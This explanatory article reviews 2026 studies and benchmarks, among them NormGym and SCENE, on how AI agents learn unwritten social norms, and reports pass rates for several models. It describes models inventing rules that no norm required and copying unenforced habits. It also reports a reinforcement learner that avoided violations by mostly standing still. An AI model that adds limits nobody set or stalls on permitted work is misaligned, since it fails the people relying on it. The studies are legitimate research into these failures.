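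1. For 200 steps, the newcomer sees a picture and a written description of the café, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess at the norm.
2. The researchers freeze its last guess.
3. The newcomer carries out three new tasks in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores the norm can't pass by luck.
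4. The newcomer passes a task only if it reaches both goals without a single violation.

The researchers count both goals and violations because an agent can avoid every violation by standing still. A conventional reinforcement learner came close to doing that. Without penalties, it always reached its goals in the café but seldom followed the norm. When it lost points for violations and collisions, it reached only about 11% of its goals and spent more than half of its steps waiting.

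The 50 norms belong to four families. The table shows how often three leading models passed the café tasks.

| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue takes one step right, then runs straight back from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
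| Allocation | 11 | Each shirt colour has its own exit | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| All | 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

Most of Sol's failures came from not knowing the norm. When the researchers told it the norm in advance, it passed 90.7% of the 150 tasks, and its failures fell from 84 to 14. The models did almost as well in unfamiliar places (51.3% for Opus 5) as in the café, which suggests they had learned more than a safe route between the tables. Four small open models hardly ever passed.

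These scores are less precise than they look because each model had only one learning period per norm and used the same frozen guess in all the tasks that followed. The 11-point gap between Opus 5 and Sol could be due to chance. The tests also covered only models available in September 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, and no results for those seem to be public yet, so 55.3% is not necessarily the limit of what language models can do.

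*NormGym* reports a human score of 88%, but this counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of the 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. If each person had only a 41% chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four independent attempts would still succeed about 88% of the time. The score shows that people can solve the tasks, as the researchers intended, but not that a typical person would beat Opus 5.

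### What models miss when others break the rule

A good learner in this café could learn the norm from the red crosses on other agents and would hardly need to break it. The models made poor use of these crosses and learned mainly from their own violations. Their guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps but little after that, although the models kept breaking the norm. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence.

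In one run, Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone wearing a different colour. It held this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a cross. It dropped the belief only when it received a cross itself. Every violation in this café is punished, so a single unpunished move should have ruled out the belief. Even in a community that punishes only 5% of violations, 173 unpunished moves would cut the odds of such a rule by a factor of about 7,000.

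The models' memory setup may explain part of this. At each step, the model received a record of the ten most recent steps, which included everyone's positions and whether the model itself had received a cross. It also received up to five older records of its own violations. Other agents' crosses appeared only in the current picture, so to remember one, the model had to mention it in its reasoning or its guess at the norm. A model whose records covered other agents' crosses as fully as its own might learn more from their mistakes. But poor records can't be the whole explanation, because Sol could see each unpunished move as it happened.

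Models also added rules that did not exist. The researchers split each model's final guess into separate rules and had Sol classify them, including the rules from Sol's own guesses. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules per norm. Of its rules, 43% had no basis in the true norm and another 29% only repeated its instructions. For one norm about the shape of the queue, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and areas to avoid, neither of which was part of the norm.

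Most such mistakes don't lower the pass rate. A newcomer that stays out of a harmless corner can still reach both goals without a violation, just as the library robot could fetch its book while avoiding a corridor open to everyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian newcomer made the same kind of mistake.

### Training a small model

The researchers then tested whether training would help. They took Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that never passed a task on its own, and trained it on 33 of the norms before testing it on the other 17. They trained separate versions on different exercises:

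| Exercise | Tasks passed with new norms |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Pick the true norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted move | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0% |
| Choose moves and judge other agents' moves | 13.7% |

The best result was seven passes in 51 tasks. The models had learned their exercises much better than this suggests. The version that only judged other agents' moves improved from 53% to 80% on new norms of the same kinds, where guessing would give 50%, but it failed every task in the café. Learning to spot violations in prepared examples evidently did not teach it to collect evidence itself over 200 steps. Even after training, watching other agents hardly changed the models' guesses. Larger models might benefit more, but the study did not train any.

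### Exclusion from a debate

A red cross is an unusually clear sanction. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), the only sanction is that other agents stop helping. Two established agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions with a newcomer and follow a hidden norm about how to write. They share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly, only if its last message followed the norm. Otherwise, they reply "No response."

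Some of the 48 norms require an emoji, a certain number of paragraphs or a message of fewer than 30 words. Others require invented words, such as "klomble" at the end of a message or "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. It only watches at first, then takes part more and more often over 50 questions.

A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates hardly ever followed the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that an agent needs a separate component, which they call a normative module, to work out norms. But they did not tell the newcomer that a norm might exist. They told it only to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others would not engage. An agent following those instructions might try being friendlier, but it would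 have no particular reason to count emojis.

The researchers tried four designs for the module, each of which uses a second language model to rewrite the newcomer's draft before sending it.

| Design | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the draft to resemble earlier conversations, without stating any rule |
| Infer + Edit | Sums up the rule in a sentence or two, then rewrites the draft to fit it |
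| Contrastive | Compares the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that they refused to answer, and states the difference as a rule |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each agent believes the rule is and how firmly that agent enforces it, then combines this with the newcomer's own guess |

All four designs helped, but the results depended heavily on the model inside the module. Infer + Edit followed the norm 6% of the time with Qwen3 8B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 63% with Gemma 4 31B. Direct Edit was the most reliable design, averaging 61%, although it includes no step for inferring the rule. More elaborate reasoning about other minds added little. Extending the Theory of Mind design to also estimate what the others thought of the newcomer raised its success on six of the norms from 20.0% to 21.1%.

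Compliance also depended on the type of norm. On average, the modules followed norms that required a symbol or fixed phrase 61% of the time, but followed norms that required a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. Some of those failures may be counting errors, since a model that has learned to write "true" exactly twice can still miscount. It is harder to explain why Qwen3 8B, with Direct Edit, obeyed a rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time but an equivalent rule about "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

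### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Direct Edit succeeded, but these newcomers might have been copying whatever they saw rather than learning a norm. To find out, Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might require a lightning bolt, while one agent also tended to include stars and another tended to use the word "side". A newcomer that copies the stars is doing what psychologists call over-imitation, which means copying actions that serve no purpose.

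Modules that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind designs, which use information about sanctions, did somewhat better than the others but still copied a lot. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every response. In another, the Contrastive module missed the required star and identified writing "velmish" as the norm.

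Copying everything can be sensible, because it gets the newcomer into the debate and an extra star does no harm. But a newcomer that always includes all four features always gets an answer, so it never learns which one it needs. It could learn this quickly by leaving some out. If exactly one of the four is the norm, a message with only the lightning bolt and the star narrows it down to two, whether or not the others reply. A second message with only one of the remaining two identifies the norm, and the newcomer misses at most two rounds of help.

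The researchers therefore made copying harder. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least 12 numbered steps. A sonnet would use up roughly half of the limit. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit, so a selective learner should have dropped the sonnets and kept the norm.

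Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every design and model. Even Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, lost more than half its performance on both measures. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models had been imitating indiscriminately all along. They contrast this with an experiment in which preschool children copied pointless actions less often when copying left them worse off.

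The conclusion is plausible, but a fall in performance is indirect evidence for it. The long habits also filled the conversations the modules had to learn from, and a lightning bolt is harder to notice in the middle of a sonnet. Even a module that copied nothing unnecessary could have done worse for that reason. In the earlier test, the modules wrote down rules that listed habits next to the true norm, which is more direct evidence that they could not tell the two apart.

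### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*NormGym* includes a similar test with a more encouraging result. For eight norms on which Sol had passed every task, the researchers gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every step. Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still passed every task for six of the eight norms.

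Sol did worse on the other two rules, both bans on using a particular door. In one case, it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the pauses, and missed the ban. So the habit of pausing misled Sol, even though it did not mistake the habit itself for the norm.

The choice of model probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Sol is much more capable than the three models that ran the modules in the debates. The researchers also chose eight norms that Sol had already mastered, so their test doesn't show how a habit would affect Sol on a norm that was difficult for it.

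The sanctions also differ. A red cross marks one agent at one moment, and the instructions define it as the sign of a norm violation. Pausing never leads to a cross, so the newcomer has clear evidence that the community doesn't punish it. "No response." applies to a whole message, usually because the message lacks something, and a missing act is harder to identify than a forbidden one, as with the customer who forgot to tip.

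The two studies also measured imitation differently. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, but a newcomer in the café could copy the pauses and still pass if it finished within 100 steps. Sol may therefore have over-imitated more than its pass rate shows. Even in the ordinary café tests, which had no added habits, Sol and Opus 5 wrote down many rules that the community did not enforce.

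### Realistic reprimands and useful hints

Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, tested how well models recognise reprimands in simulated group chats. Like most reprimands in a library, these are more explicit than "No response." and less explicit than a red cross. The tested model joins as a newcomer and is not told that there is a norm. Other language models play the members, who follow the hidden norm and sanction the newcomer for breaking it. In one chat, for example, students respond to bad exam results with dark jokes, and offering sympathy breaks the norm.

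The researchers measured how often the newcomer backed down within three turns of a sanction, for instance by apologising or changing its tone. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%, while four open models ranged from 58% to 72%. Across all the models, the newcomer backed down 80% of the time after direct criticism but only 61% after mocking imitation. The models seem to have missed some of the mockery. Similarly, a library robot might understand "please take that outside" but not a reader who pretends to shout into a phone.

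Backing down shows only that a model detected the disapproval, since it can apologise without identifying what it did wrong. Its later actions are better evidence of learning. The more examples of the norm Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen before first violating it, the less often they tended to violate it afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The open models showed no clear relationship.

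The models' own tendencies also interfered with learning the norms. The models complied 99% of the time when the group used informal address, but only 64% when it used formal address. A test with only informal groups would have made them look far better at learning norms than they were. Jacniacki and Bilski avoided this by testing norms in opposing pairs.

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) measured how much it helps to tell a model that a norm may exist. Eight models read 38 group chats whose members followed a hidden norm, and wrote the next message in each. With ordinary instructions, the models followed the norm in 33% of chats on average. When the instructions added that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, the average rose to 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 37% to 84% and Claude Fable 5 from 47% to 82%, but GPT-5.5 hardly changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 fell by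 about 11 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the answers, which may have favoured it. Nobody in these chats objects to anything, so a model can succeed by copying a habit, and the test can't separate learning a norm from over-imitation. However, the test shows that some models can pick up a group's pattern from a few examples but don't look for one unless somebody suggests it. This may partly explain why the newcomer without a module did so badly in the debates.

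The four tests differ in so many ways that their percentages can't be compared directly.

| Test | Sanction | What the newcomer knows about the norm | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NormGym* | A red cross that everyone can see | That it should infer one, and what the cross means | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Wynn and colleagues | "No response." | Nothing without a module; most modules look for a hidden rule | Claude Sonnet without a module, Gemma 4 31B with one |
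| Jacniacki and Bilski | Criticism, mockery and other reactions in a chat | Nothing | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Winiarek and colleagues | None | Nothing, or that there may be one | Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Library staff could easily give a new robot this hint by telling it that the reading room has unwritten rules and that it should watch how people react to each other as well as to the robot. They should then check that the hint helps their particular model and doesn't lead it to treat every reader's habit as a rule.
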